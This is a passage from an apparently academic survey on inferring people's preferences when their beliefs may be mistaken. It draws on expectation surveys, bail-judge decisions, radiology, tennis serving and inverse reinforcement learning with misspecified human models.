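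An invented example shows why this matters. Maya expects to earn twice as much with a business degree as with a humanities degree, and gives herself an 80% chance of choosing business over humanities. Leo expects to earn the same with either, and gives himself a 20% chance. A researcher comparing them would conclude that expected pay has a very large effect on the choice. After seeing the real figures, Maya expects to earn 1.5 times as much in business, but her chance of choosing it falls only to 78%. This implies that expected pay has about a tenth of that effect. At that rate, Maya would still have a 75% chance of choosing business if she expected equal pay, so most of the difference between her and Leo is taste.

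The real students were more like Maya than the simple comparison suggests. Those who liked a subject also tended to expect high pay from it, so an analysis of the first round alone greatly exaggerated the effect of earnings. Using both rounds, Wiswall and Zafar estimate that if a student expected 1% more pay from a subject, her chance of graduating in it would rise by only 0.03 to 0.07%. Expecting 10% more pay would therefore raise a 30% chance to about 30.2% at most. Expected earnings and ability affected students' plans, but taste mattered most.

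One explanation for the link between taste and expected pay is that students overstate the pay in subjects they have already chosen. If Maya overstates her business salary by the same percentage in both rounds, the exaggeration has little effect on the measured change. But measuring the change doesn't help if she lowers her stated chance of choosing business to seem consistent with the salary forecast she has just lowered. Wiswall and Zafar think that students had little reason to please the researchers in an anonymous online survey. That is probably true of deliberate flattery, but people can also want to seem consistent to themselves.

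Careless answers are a bigger concern, because subtracting one noisy number from another leaves a noisier one, and noise in the beliefs makes their effect look smaller than it is. That could produce a gap between the two estimates in the same direction as the main finding. Wiswall and Zafar argue that even fairly large errors couldn't explain a gap this wide. They also show that the revisions weren't random. Students who had underestimated what graduates earn tended to raise their forecasts of their own pay, and students who saw more specific figures responded more strongly to them.

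The revisions were small, however. A student who learned that she had underestimated average pay by 10% raised her forecast of her own pay by about 0.8%. This may be reasonable, since she knows things about herself that the national average doesn't reflect. But researchers can't assume that people who are shown the truth now believe it about their own case, so the survey had to ask for their beliefs a second time.

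The subtraction cancels everything that stayed the same during the few minutes between the two rounds, and all of it is counted as "taste". That includes how much a student enjoys the subject, but also the courses she would have to repeat if she switched. Wiswall and Zafar found that these fixed terms mattered more for third-year students than for younger ones, as we would expect if the terms partly reflect how hard it is to switch. They also include any false belief that the survey neither asked about nor corrected. A student who avoids engineering because she wrongly thinks engineers work alone would be counted as disliking engineering.

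The method also fails if the pay figures change beliefs that the survey didn't measure. A student who learns that a job pays well may infer that it is stressful. Her plans would then hardly change, and the researchers would conclude that she cares little about money. They asked about as many aspects of later life as they could to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that they can't test for it directly.

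### Asking about hypothetical choices

Giving someone information helps reveal their preferences only if it changes their beliefs. Annotator 2 already knew the success rates, so telling him about them would not help the researcher separate his beliefs from his values. The researcher could instead ask him to imagine that treatment B worked 95% of the time and choose again.

Asher Blass, Saul Lach and Manski used hypothetical questions to find out what people would pay for a more reliable electricity supply. They described several options and asked for the percent chance of choosing each. As Koşar and O'Dea set it out, the model is

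log(q_j / q_1) = (X_j − X_1) b + u_j

where q_j is the stated chance of choosing option j, X_j lists its features, such as price and the number of power cuts, b is the average value that people put on each feature, and u_j is how far this person's values depart from the average. Suppose a customer gives a 73% chance of choosing the more reliable of two suppliers when they cost the same, and a 50% chance when it costs £10 a month more. The extra £10 exactly cancels the benefit, so the reliability is worth £10 a month to her.

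This formula can't use an answer of 0 or 100%, because its log-odds are infinite. Researchers can replace 100% with a number just below it. Wiswall and Zafar used 99.9%, which gives log-odds of 6.9, but 99.99% would have been just as reasonable and gives 9.2. This arbitrary choice could change an average a lot, so Blass, Lach and Manski fit the median instead. If three people answer 60%, 70% and 100%, the median is 70% whatever number just below 100% replaces the third answer.

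A percentage also gives the researcher more information than a single stated choice. A hypothetical question always leaves out something that a person would know when making the real decision, so someone who has to name one supplier is guessing what she would do. Manski argues that she should be able to say how unsure she is. If she gives one supplier a 70% chance, the remaining 30% allows for things she would find out later, such as how her neighbours rate each supplier.

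This works only if a respondent's guesses about the unstated details don't depend on the details in the question. If she assumes that the more expensive supplier also has better customer service, she will seem not to mind the price. Researchers usually tell people that the options are identical except for the features listed, but they can't make people imagine them that way.

Dominitz and Manski faced a subtler version of this problem when they asked high school students in Wisconsin what they would earn with and without a college degree. If they had asked a student to suppose that she had decided against college, she might have imagined someone with worse grades than hers and forecast that person's pay. They therefore described each level of schooling without giving a reason for it. Manski still isn't certain that the students understood the difference between having a level of schooling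 and choosing it. Annotators must often fill in missing details too, because prompts rarely include who is asking or why.

Delavande and Zafar tested a model against hypothetical choices they hadn't used to fit it. They asked students in Pakistan to rank different types of university and say what they expected from each. They estimated that features such as a university's ideology and parents' approval mattered more than expected earnings. They also asked the students how they would rank the universities if money were no obstacle, and the model's predictions for that case closely matched the students' answers. This is good evidence that the model captured how students think about the decision, though it was both fitted and tested on students' own statements.

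With enough hypothetical questions, researchers can estimate each person's preferences separately. Wiswall and Zafar did this in a 2018 study by asking undergraduates about invented jobs that differed in pay, flexibility and the risk of dismissal. Researchers using this method don't have to assume, as they do with pooled feedback data, that people with the same beliefs also have the same tastes, or the reverse.

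### Where the method stands

Large surveys now routinely ask people about their expectations, and Koşar and O'Dea cite several studies that found these expectations often differ from the accurate ones economists used to assume. In a 2025 paper, Grant Miller, Áureo de Paula and Christine Valente use women's beliefs about contraception to show that misjudging the risk of pregnancy helps explain why many women in sub-Saharan Africa who want to avoid pregnancy don't use contraceptives.

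Koşar and O'Dea see two main gaps. Surveys often measure expectations much better than preferences or constraints, so a model's estimate of the effect of expectations may include the effects of other factors. Most models also treat measured beliefs as fixed. This is fine for explaining a past choice, but a new policy may change what people expect, and a model based only on their old expectations can't predict how.

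Surveys are also slow. Wiswall and Zafar needed an hour and a half of each student's time to study one decision among five options, and a chatbot developer may want to know about thousands of prompts, so methods that don't require asking people what they expect are attractive. *Estimating Choice Models with Unobserved Expectations over Attributes* (Reynaert, Xu and Zhao, 2025) proposes two ways to estimate preferences when researchers can't observe expectations. Both model people as forming expectations from different sets of information. One method approximates the population with a limited number of groups, each with its own information, and gives a single estimate of preferences, while the other assumes less and gives a range. Both rely on assumptions that limit what people might know, and Manski wanted to replace assumptions of this kind with survey questions.

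## Records of real decisions with known outcomes

Records of decisions and their outcomes can sometimes reveal mistaken beliefs without anyone asking about them. Suppose a judge keeps releasing defendants who then miss their court dates, while jailing others who would have turned up. She may value some defendants' freedom more than others', or she may be wrong about who will turn up. With thousands of her decisions and their outcomes, a researcher can sometimes rule out the first explanation. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when this is possible and applies the resulting test to judges in New York City.

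### From a judge's values to a threshold

New York City judges decide whether to release or detain people awaiting trial, and under the city's system they are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge can err by detaining someone who would have appeared or by releasing someone who doesn't. Let d be the weight she gives the first error and 1 − d the weight she gives the second. Only the relative weights matter, so they can be set to add up to 1.

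Suppose a judge assigns a loss of d to detaining a defendant needlessly and 1 − d to releasing one who then misses court. If she thinks a defendant has a probability p of failing to appear, releasing him has an expected loss of p(1 − d) and detaining him has an expected loss of (1 − p)d. Releasing has the lower expected loss whenever p is less than d, so d describes her preferences and is also her threshold for release. If she considers a needless detention a third as bad as a missed court date, d is 0.25, and she releases anyone she thinks has less than a 25% chance of missing court.

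Now suppose her beliefs are accurate. Everyone she released had a chance of at most d, so no group of released defendants should fail to appear more often than that. Everyone she detained had a chance of at least d. Therefore

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ d ≤ lowest failure rate in any detained group

If one group of defendants the judge released misses court more often than another group she detained would have if released, no value of d fits her decisions. She could have had fewer missed court dates with the same number of detentions by detaining some defendants from the first group and releasing as many from the second. Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake.

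Judges also learn things in the courtroom that never reach the record, such as whether a defendant's family came to support him. The test allows for any amount of this private information. The judge released only people whose chance, given everything she knew, was at most d, so their average chance is also at most d.

If a judge passes the test, we can put bounds on her preferences. Suppose her riskiest released group fails to appear 25% of the time and her safest detained group would have failed to appear 40% of the time. Then d lies between 0.25 and 0.40, which means she considers a needless detention between a third and two thirds as bad as a missed court date.

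### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Nobody knows how often detained defendants would have failed to appear in court, because they were not released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Without some limit on what the missing outcomes could be, every judge passes the test, because she may have correctly predicted that everyone she detained would fail to appear.

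The limit comes from other judges' decisions. New York assigns judges to court shifts by rotation, so the assignment of defendants to judges is close to random within a given court and shift pattern. The outcomes of people released by a lenient judge therefore show what would have happened if a stricter judge had released some of the people they detained.

For example, take defendants with short criminal records. A strict judge detains 40% of them, and another 6% go free and miss court. A lenient judge detains only 10%, and 8% go free and miss court. Even if everyone the lenient judge detained would have missed court, the share of the whole group who would miss court if released can't exceed 8% + 10% = 18%. The strict judge's released defendants account for 6 of those 18 percentage points. That leaves at most 12 points for the 40% she detained, so at most 12/40 = 30% of them would have missed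 court.

The strict judge fails the test if 40% of the defendants with long records whom she released fail to appear, because d would then have to be both at least 0.40 and at most 0.30.

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback have the same problem if they see outcomes only for the answers that annotators approved. But they can often solve it more easily than a court can. If an annotator rejects a piece of code, the developer can still run it, whereas a court can't go back and release a defendant to see what he would have done.

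### Which preferences to rule out

The strict judge might still have accurate beliefs. Perhaps she has a threshold of 0.40 for people with long records and 0.30 for people with short ones, because she minds needlessly detaining the first group more. That would be an odd preference, but her decisions don't rule it out. Rambachan proves that a judge's decisions are always consistent with accurate beliefs if every recorded characteristic can affect her preferences and the missing outcomes leave room for useful private information.

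The researcher therefore needs an exclusion restriction, here a list of characteristics that affect only what the judge believes. Rambachan suggests three ways to choose the list: follow earlier research, follow legal or social norms about what ought to matter, or try several lists and report how the answer changes. The New York study uses four lists, one for each row of the table. All four include a history of missing court, and any characteristic left off a list may affect the judges' preferences.

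| What can affect preferences | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The percentages come from the 2022 draft of Rambachan's paper, which uses arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. The main sample has 569,256 cases and 265 judges, but the test covers only the 25 judges who heard the most cases, each with at least 5,000. Testing 25 judges would produce some failures by chance, so the last column uses a stricter standard that keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. According to the published abstract, at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, which corresponds to five of these 25. That figure is a lower bound for the 25 judges tested and is only weak evidence about the other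 240.

More judges fail in the last row, even though allowing more characteristics to affect preferences should make it easier to excuse a judge. This is probably because the test doesn't compare every combination of characteristics. There are 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each, so Rambachan trains a model to predict who will miss court and sorts defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The model and bands are made separately for each set of characteristics that can affect preferences, so the last two rows group the same defendants differently.

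### How the judges were wrong

Among the judges who failed, the largest errors all involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Where the data were informative, they implied that the judges underreacted to the difference between high and low risk. In an example from the paper, one group of defendants has an 80% chance of failing to appear and another has a 20% chance, but the judge thinks the chances are 67% and 33%. The two groups' odds of failing to appear differ by a factor of 16, but the judge believes they differ by a factor of 4.

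An earlier study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges' decisions directly with those of a predictive model. Rambachan points out that interpreting the differences as judges' errors requires assuming that all judges have the same preferences and equally good private information, and that their preferences don't vary with the defendant. Rambachan's test makes none of these assumptions and doesn't depend on the judges disagreeing with an algorithm.

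The difference affects how to correct the mistakes. Rambachan calculated the effect of replacing the judges who had failed with an algorithm. Replacing them only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk never made the worst-case outcome worse, and in some cases improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them for every defendant could make it up to 25% worse, depending on how bad a needless detention is. The judges seem to have had useful information about defendants in the middle of the range that the algorithm lacked.

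One objection is that a judge might care about whether a defendant commits another crime, not just whether he comes to court. Rambachan repeated the analysis counting a new arrest as a failure too, and got similar results. Another is that judges can also set bail, so some people in the "detained" group are there because they couldn't pay. When the test allows for judges predicting who can pay, the decisions of at least 32% of judges are inconsistent with accurate beliefs.

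Random assignment of judges is harder to establish. The assignment passed a check for randomness in the full sample but failed it for young black defendants, though the imbalances were small. This is a little worrying because most of the largest errors involved black defendants. A different method of putting bounds on the missing outcomes, which doesn't rely on random assignment, gave similar results.

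Passing the test, however, is weak evidence that a judge's beliefs are right. The test allows for any private information consistent with the limits on the missing outcomes, so many judges whose beliefs are wrong will pass.

### Prejudice or a false belief?

When race is allowed to affect preferences, the test compares defendants only with others of the same race, so it cannot detect a judge who is wrong about one race as a whole.

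Suppose a judge detains any defendant she thinks has more than a 30% chance of missing court, but believes that black defendants are one and a half times as likely to miss court as they really are. She will then detain any black defendant whose true chance is above 20%. A researcher who assumes that her beliefs are accurate will infer a threshold of 30% for white defendants and 20% for black defendants, and conclude that she cares less about needlessly detaining black people, which economists call taste-based discrimination. As with the two annotators who favoured treatment A, learning the true rates would change the mistaken judge's decisions but not a prejudiced judge's.

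Aislinn Bohren and colleagues describe this as an identification problem in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2020). Statistical discrimination means treating people differently because of beliefs about their group. Economists had often assumed that these beliefs were accurate, which makes discrimination based on false beliefs look like prejudice. Judges with false beliefs and prejudiced judges harm the same defendants, so the distinction doesn't excuse either, but it affects which remedy is likely to work.

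Rambachan notes that the negative results in this area come from settings where every characteristic affects both preferences and beliefs. Adding a defendant's court record, which affects only beliefs, gives the researcher something to test. But the test identifies mistakes about the court record, not about race.

### Paying too much for insurance

In health insurance, the outcome is a medical bill, and researchers usually want to know how much people dislike risk. Someone who pays more for a generous plan than it is likely to save her may dislike risk, but she may also have misunderstood the cheaper plan.

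Suppose the generous plan costs an extra $2,000 a year and covers everything. With the cheaper plan, an employee has a 50% chance of paying $3,000 in bills, and otherwise pays nothing. Her expected bill is $1,500, so the generous plan costs her $500 more on average. A researcher who assumes that she understands both plans will infer that avoiding the risk is worth at least $500 to her. But if she wrongly thinks the possible bill is $5,000, she expects to pay $2,500 on average under the cheaper plan and would choose the generous one even if she didn't mind risk.

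In 2015 Benjamin Handel and Jonathan Kolstad studied how employees at a large employer chose between a generous health plan and a cheaper one. They combined records of plan choices and medical claims with a survey of what the employees knew about the plans. Their estimates of the employees' risk aversion fell when they accounted for misinformation and for the hassle people expected from the cheaper plan. An analysis that ignored misinformation would therefore have overstated how much employees valued protection from risk, and so how much they would lose if the employer withdrew the generous plan.

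Handel and Kolstad needed the survey to find out why people were overpaying. The claims records alone could only show that a plan was a bad deal on average, and a strong enough dislike of risk can explain almost any bad deal of this sort. The judges' decisions were more informative because each judge had to apply the same threshold to many groups, and no single threshold could explain all the decisions.

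### Caution or lack of skill?

Radiologists differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Some may worry more about missing a case, or some may be worse at telling who has it. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu separated these two explanations in a 2022 study by looking at missed cases as well as diagnoses.

Suppose two radiologists each see 100 similar patients, 15 of whom have pneumonia. Both consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, so both diagnose anyone with more than a 10% chance of having pneumonia. The first can identify all 15 cases. The second can only sort patients into 50 who look suspicious, of whom 13 have pneumonia, and 50 who look healthy, of whom 2 have it. The chances of pneumonia in her two groups are 26% and 4%, so she diagnoses all 50 patients who look suspicious.

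| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 15 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 37 |
| Missed cases | 0 | 2 |

The second radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in more patients than the first but also misses more cases. If the two were equally skilled and differed only in caution, the one who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. So if their patients are similar, at least part of the difference must be skill. Someone who saw only the number of diagnoses might conclude that the second radiologist was more afraid of missing pneumonia.

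According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, the study analysed more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases. Differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Chan and colleagues also estimated that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, which leads less skilled radiologists to diagnose pneumonia more readily, as in the example.

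The second radiologist, however, correctly believes that 26% of one group and 4% of the other have pneumonia, so giving her these averages wouldn't change her diagnoses. She lacks only the ability to divide the groups further. Likewise, developers can't assume that an annotator who flags too many answers as dangerous is unusually cautious or overestimates the danger. She may just find it hard to tell dangerous answers from safe ones.

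### When the payoff is known

In professional tennis, researchers can reasonably assume that the server wants to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses this assumption to infer what servers believe. Players serve to the receiver's left, right or body, and vary the direction so that the receiver can't predict it. If a server's beliefs are accurate and he plays as well as possible, all the directions he uses in a given situation should give him the same chance of winning. If one gave him a better chance, he should use it more often.

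Anderson and colleagues set the payoff at 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. With the payoff fixed, they can infer what a server must believe about each direction for his choices to make sense, then compare those beliefs with what happened. Treating every combination of score and recent serves separately would require 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, so they assume a simpler pattern that describes the server's choices and their results with 44.

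One study looked at ten pairings of elite tennis players on hard courts. For each pairing, it calculated the serving strategy that would win most often if the receiver didn't adapt, and compared that with how the server actually served.

| Server and receiver | Estimated chance of winning a service game | With the calculated strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 88% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 94% |
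| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% |

A small improvement on each point can add up to a large one over a game. A player who wins 50% of points wins 50% of service games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62%.

Players might also serve badly because they don't think far enough ahead. Anderson and colleagues tested this by calculating the best strategy for a player who has accurate beliefs but tries only to win the current point. It does almost as well as the strategy that plans the whole game. Federer would win 87% of his service games against Djokovic with the first strategy and 88% with the second, and Nadal would do equally well with either. They conclude that false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than poor planning, explain most of what the players lose by serving badly.

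The beliefs that the researchers infer still depend on how far ahead they assume a player is planning. If they assume Nadal plans the whole game when serving to Federer, they infer that he expects to win only 64% of his service games, though he actually won 79%. If they assume he thinks only about the current point, they infer about 81%. In most pairings, the models with less planning fit better. So even when the payoff is known, researchers can't identify a person's beliefs unless they also know how that person turns beliefs into choices.

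A referee raised the problem of private information. A player may know that his shoulder hurts and avoid a serve that looks good in the data. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategy uses only public information, such as the score and the direction of recent serves, and still wins more often on average. If the estimated gains are real, this is a good reply, because a player who also knows about his shoulder should be able to do at least as well.

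There are reasons to doubt their size. Earlier studies, including a 2023 study of nearly 500,000 serves, found that serves to the left and right were about equally successful. Anderson and colleagues found the same for most of their ten pairings when they ignored the direction of a player's previous serves. When they took it into account, they rejected equal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten. Yet in eight of the ten, they found no significant evidence that the direction of previous serves affected the next serve's success.

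Choosing the best strategy from uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate its benefits, because some directions look good only by luck. The researchers tried to correct for this by testing the strategy against 500 randomly altered versions of their estimates. But the altered versions are centred on the same estimates they used to choose the strategy, so any luck in those estimates remains. Testing the strategy on matches they hadn't used would have been more convincing. They say the ultimate test would be an experiment in which players tried the new strategies, though receivers might soon adapt.

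## Inverse reinforcement learning when people misunderstand the environment

The tennis researchers knew that servers wanted to win, so they could work out what servers believed. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the analyst usually assumes instead that people know how the world works, and infers what they want.

Suppose a company rents out boats for crossing a river. Each boat has a button 1 that steers to the left bank and a button 2 that steers to the right, but the labels are so bad that customers think it's the other way round. Each customer crosses only once, so nobody learns. The right bank is worth 2 more to them than the left, so under the softmax rule 88% of them press button 1. An analyst who assumes that they understand the controls will conclude that the left bank is worth 2 more. An autopilot trained on that reward function would take every customer to the left bank,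 which they value less.

Write q for the probability that customers give to button 1 steering right, and suppose they expect button 2 to do the opposite. Then

2 = (2q − 1) × (value of right bank − value of left bank)

The right bank comes out worth 2 more with q = 1, which is correct, and 2 less with q = 0. If customers were only 75% sure that button 1 steered right, the same behaviour would mean that the right bank was worth 4 more.

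### How wrong can the model of the person be?

No model of how people behave is perfect, so it matters a lot whether a slightly wrong model produces a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that either can happen.

Hong and colleagues show that when people choose from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a dial, a slightly wrong model of how they choose can lead an analyst to badly wrong reward parameters. For any model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and for whom every recorded action was the most likely one. The analyst's estimate of this person's reward parameters has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

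For example, suppose a woman sets a dial to 0.7314, and a parameter θ determines which settings she likes. She chooses almost exactly as the model predicts, except that if her θ is close to 0, she very strongly prefers settings extremely close to 0.7314. That range is so narrow that this preference hardly affects her behaviour overall. But it makes her choice of 0.7314 overwhelming evidence that θ is close to 0, and an analyst who doesn't know about the preference will miss that evidence.

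Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points that end up in the dataset. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming log-concavity. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must always bend downwards, by at least some amount c. An action that has started to become less likely as a reward rises can't become more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

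expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. This is the average logarithm of how many times likelier her actions really were than the model predicted, and it is 0 if the model is exactly right.

Log-concavity is a strong assumption. It fails in a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe, and in any state where a person would do the same thing whatever she wanted.

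For false beliefs about dynamics, they also prove that

D ≤ [2 × number of actions × R / (1 − γ)²] × Δ

where R is the size of the largest reward and Δ is the largest gap between the dynamics she believes in and the dynamics the analyst assumes, adding up the differences over all next states. This guarantees that the error disappears as the analyst's account of her beliefs improves, but it's very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket equals 1,000. If she thinks a move fails 10% of the time and the analyst assumes 11%, Δ is 0.02 and the bound on D is 20. A model with a D of 20 would typically give her actions a probability about 500 million times too low, so the bound says almost nothing about an error of this size.

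The experiments are more reassuring. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person can head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a waypoint worth 1. Her moves go astray 30% of the time, and she is trapped if she lands in lava. She underestimates the risk of going astray, so she heads for the goal when she should stop at the waypoint. An analyst who assumes the simulated person knows the risk will attribute her choice to how much she values the goal. The error in the inferred value grew gradually as her beliefs got worse. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, when simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines.

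The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they reached landing pads off to the side. The researchers then moved the assumed model in steps from near-perfect play to the imitation policy, and the error in the inferred reward fell. The error had to be small at the end, because by then the model was the same policy that had produced the data, but it is encouraging that the error didn't rise sharply along the way. However, the reward function in these tests had only one unknown number, and the theory assumes that the data would identify the reward if the model of the person were right, so this work leaves out the hardest part of separating beliefs from preferences.

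Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test. They call a model robust to an error if an algorithm with unlimited data would still learn a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model is a softmax rule in which the action values assume perfect play after the current step. It is robust when the person tries every action sometimes and takes the best action most often, however their mistakes are distributed. A model that assumes perfect play throughout isn't robust to any error.

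People with false beliefs, however, may take the wrong action most often, as the boat customers do. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to errors in the dynamics, however small. They prove the same for errors in the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

A person's behaviour shows only the average value she places on the outcomes she expects. Suppose she thinks a lever is equally likely to give her an apple or a pear, and she acts as though pulling it is worth 5. She might value the apple at 10 and the pear at 0, or the reverse. If the lever really gives an apple 90% of the time, pulling it is worth 9 to her in the first case and 1 in the second. Even an analyst who knew her exact beliefs couldn't tell whether she should pull it or take something else worth 4.

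These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, who study how large the error is rather than whether it exists. Skalse and Abate expect that nearly correct dynamics would lead to nearly correct policies, but leave this for later work. They also note that their counterexamples may disappear if the analyst can rule out most reward functions in advance, as Hong and colleagues did by leaving only one number unknown.

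People can also be wrong about what their options are. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, wrong assumptions about the options often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. The worst losses came when the person had overlooked the best option and the robot had also left out some of the options she did consider. These losses could be ten times as large as the worst losses from either error alone.

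### Fitting rewards and beliefs together

An obvious response is to estimate both. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, start from three unknowns, which are the expert's reward function, the dynamics she believes in and the real dynamics. Their algorithm looks for the combination that makes the whole record most probable. Each step of the record, in which she takes action a in state s and ends up in s′, contributes

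log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)

Her policy π depends on her rewards and her beliefs, while P is the real dynamics. The analyst therefore can't infer where she expected to end up from where she did end up without assuming a connection between the two. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assume that she knows the real dynamics, which is the rational expectations assumption again. This lets the algorithm use the outcomes as evidence of her beliefs, but it also rules out false beliefs.

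They wanted instead to learn from fewer demonstrations. Experts avoid bad places, so their demonstrations contain little data about what happens there, but the avoidance is evidence about those places. In the main test, a simulated traveller crosses a grid based on a satellite image, where moves succeed 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. If she goes the long way round a forest, the algorithm can infer that moving through it is unreliable, even if she has hardly ever tried. It estimated the dynamics more accurately than two other methods that used only the recorded moves, and predicted her behaviour better, including on a second map.

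If the algorithm doesn't assume that she knows the real dynamics, it faces the same ambiguity as the analyst in the bridge example, because a higher reward and more optimistic beliefs can explain the same action. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this by adding a prior, which specifies how plausible different rewards and beliefs are before her behaviour is observed. When several explanations fit her behaviour equally well, the analyst's choice of prior determines which one is most probable.

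### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch a person do tasks whose goals they know, which shows what she believes. They then use those beliefs to work out her goals in other tasks. The boat company could do this by offering a prize worth 2 for reaching the right bank to customers who otherwise don't care where they land. If 88% press button 1, then 2 = (2q − 1) × 2, so q = 1, and the company knows that these customers have the buttons the wrong way round. It can then interpret what other customers do.

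For longer tasks, the method has four steps:

1. Choose several training tasks with known reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and record what the person does in each.
2. Give each task i its own action values Qᵢ, but use a single model T of the dynamics she believes in for all the tasks.
3. Search for the Qs and the T that make her recorded actions most probable under the softmax rule, subject to the constraint below.
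4. Run ordinary IRL on tasks with unknown goals, using T in place of the real dynamics.

The constraint, for every task, state and action, is

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

where, as before, Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp Qᵢ(s, b). This is the soft Bellman equation. Without it, the Qs could fit her actions perfectly and reveal nothing about T. With it, they have to be the values that someone with the goal Rᵢ and the beliefs T would calculate. The algorithm doesn't enforce the constraint exactly. It minimises

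−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ [error in the soft Bellman equation]²

where πᵢ is the softmax policy that follows from Qᵢ, and ρ controls how heavily errors in the equation count. When there are too many states to check them all, it checks a random sample.

Reddy and colleagues need to know the real dynamics and the rewards in the training tasks, and they assume the person's beliefs stay the same. Their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the right beliefs too difficult to learn.

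Even when the rewards are known, one task isn't enough to work out what she believes about the buttons. The algorithm could infer that she thinks every button takes her straight to the target, which would explain anything she did. Adding tasks with different targets helps, because she can't expect the same button to take her to all of them. The researchers also assume that she expects each button to do something that one of the buttons really does, so she could confuse left with down but not expect to teleport.

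This second assumption greatly reduces the number of unknowns. On a 7-by-7 grid with four buttons, an unrestricted T has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free numbers. If she can only confuse the buttons, though perhaps differently in each cell, there are 49 × 4 × 3 = 588. Each training task supplies at most 49 × 3 = 147 numbers, so four tasks might be enough to identify her confusion about the buttons. Even 49 tasks, one for each possible target, would supply at most 7,203 numbers, which is too few to identify an unrestricted T in general.

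Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a grid of this size with simulated people whose buttons they had scrambled. Its estimates of these people's beliefs became more accurate as the researchers added tasks, and it did much better when the scrambling was the same in every cell than when it varied from cell to cell. In another simulation, a person moved a dot with arrow keys, thinking that the keys set its speed when they really set its acceleration. She kept overshooting, and the algorithm correctly inferred that she thought the dot had no inertia.

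They also tested whether the learned beliefs help recover what people want, using the grid with the same scrambling everywhere. Ordinary IRL failed to learn the reward function, but succeeded when given the learned beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, where each of nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order. To represent what players believed about the physics, the researchers drew 100 random combinations of settings for seven features of the game, such as engine power and game speed, and estimated how much weight to put on each combination. The players' actions made the most sense for a game that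 ran more slowly than the real one.

The help worked by translating between the two games. When a player pressed a key, the system calculated where the craft would have gone next in the slower game, then fired whichever thruster would bring the real craft closest to that. Players succeeded significantly more often with help and crashed significantly less. They also rated their agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including these four:

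| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The difference for "my actions were carried out" wasn't statistically significant. So even without help, players mostly felt that the game carried out their inputs but that the results weren't what they intended, as you would expect if they misunderstood the physics.

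Being too slow would also feel like that. The help cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't keep up might have benefited just as much. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Comparing their system with one that only slowed the craft down would have helped to settle this. The study also didn't infer an unknown reward function from anyone's mistaken play, so the evidence for that step comes only from simulation.

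The method works best when a few numbers can describe a person's beliefs. In the tasks with continuous movement, Reddy and colleagues used at most seven, and they think using more would require better ways to rule out implausible beliefs. Anna Rafferty and colleagues had earlier used a similar method to diagnose students' misconceptions in educational games, but it could only choose from a list of possible misconceptions.

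### Inverse planning

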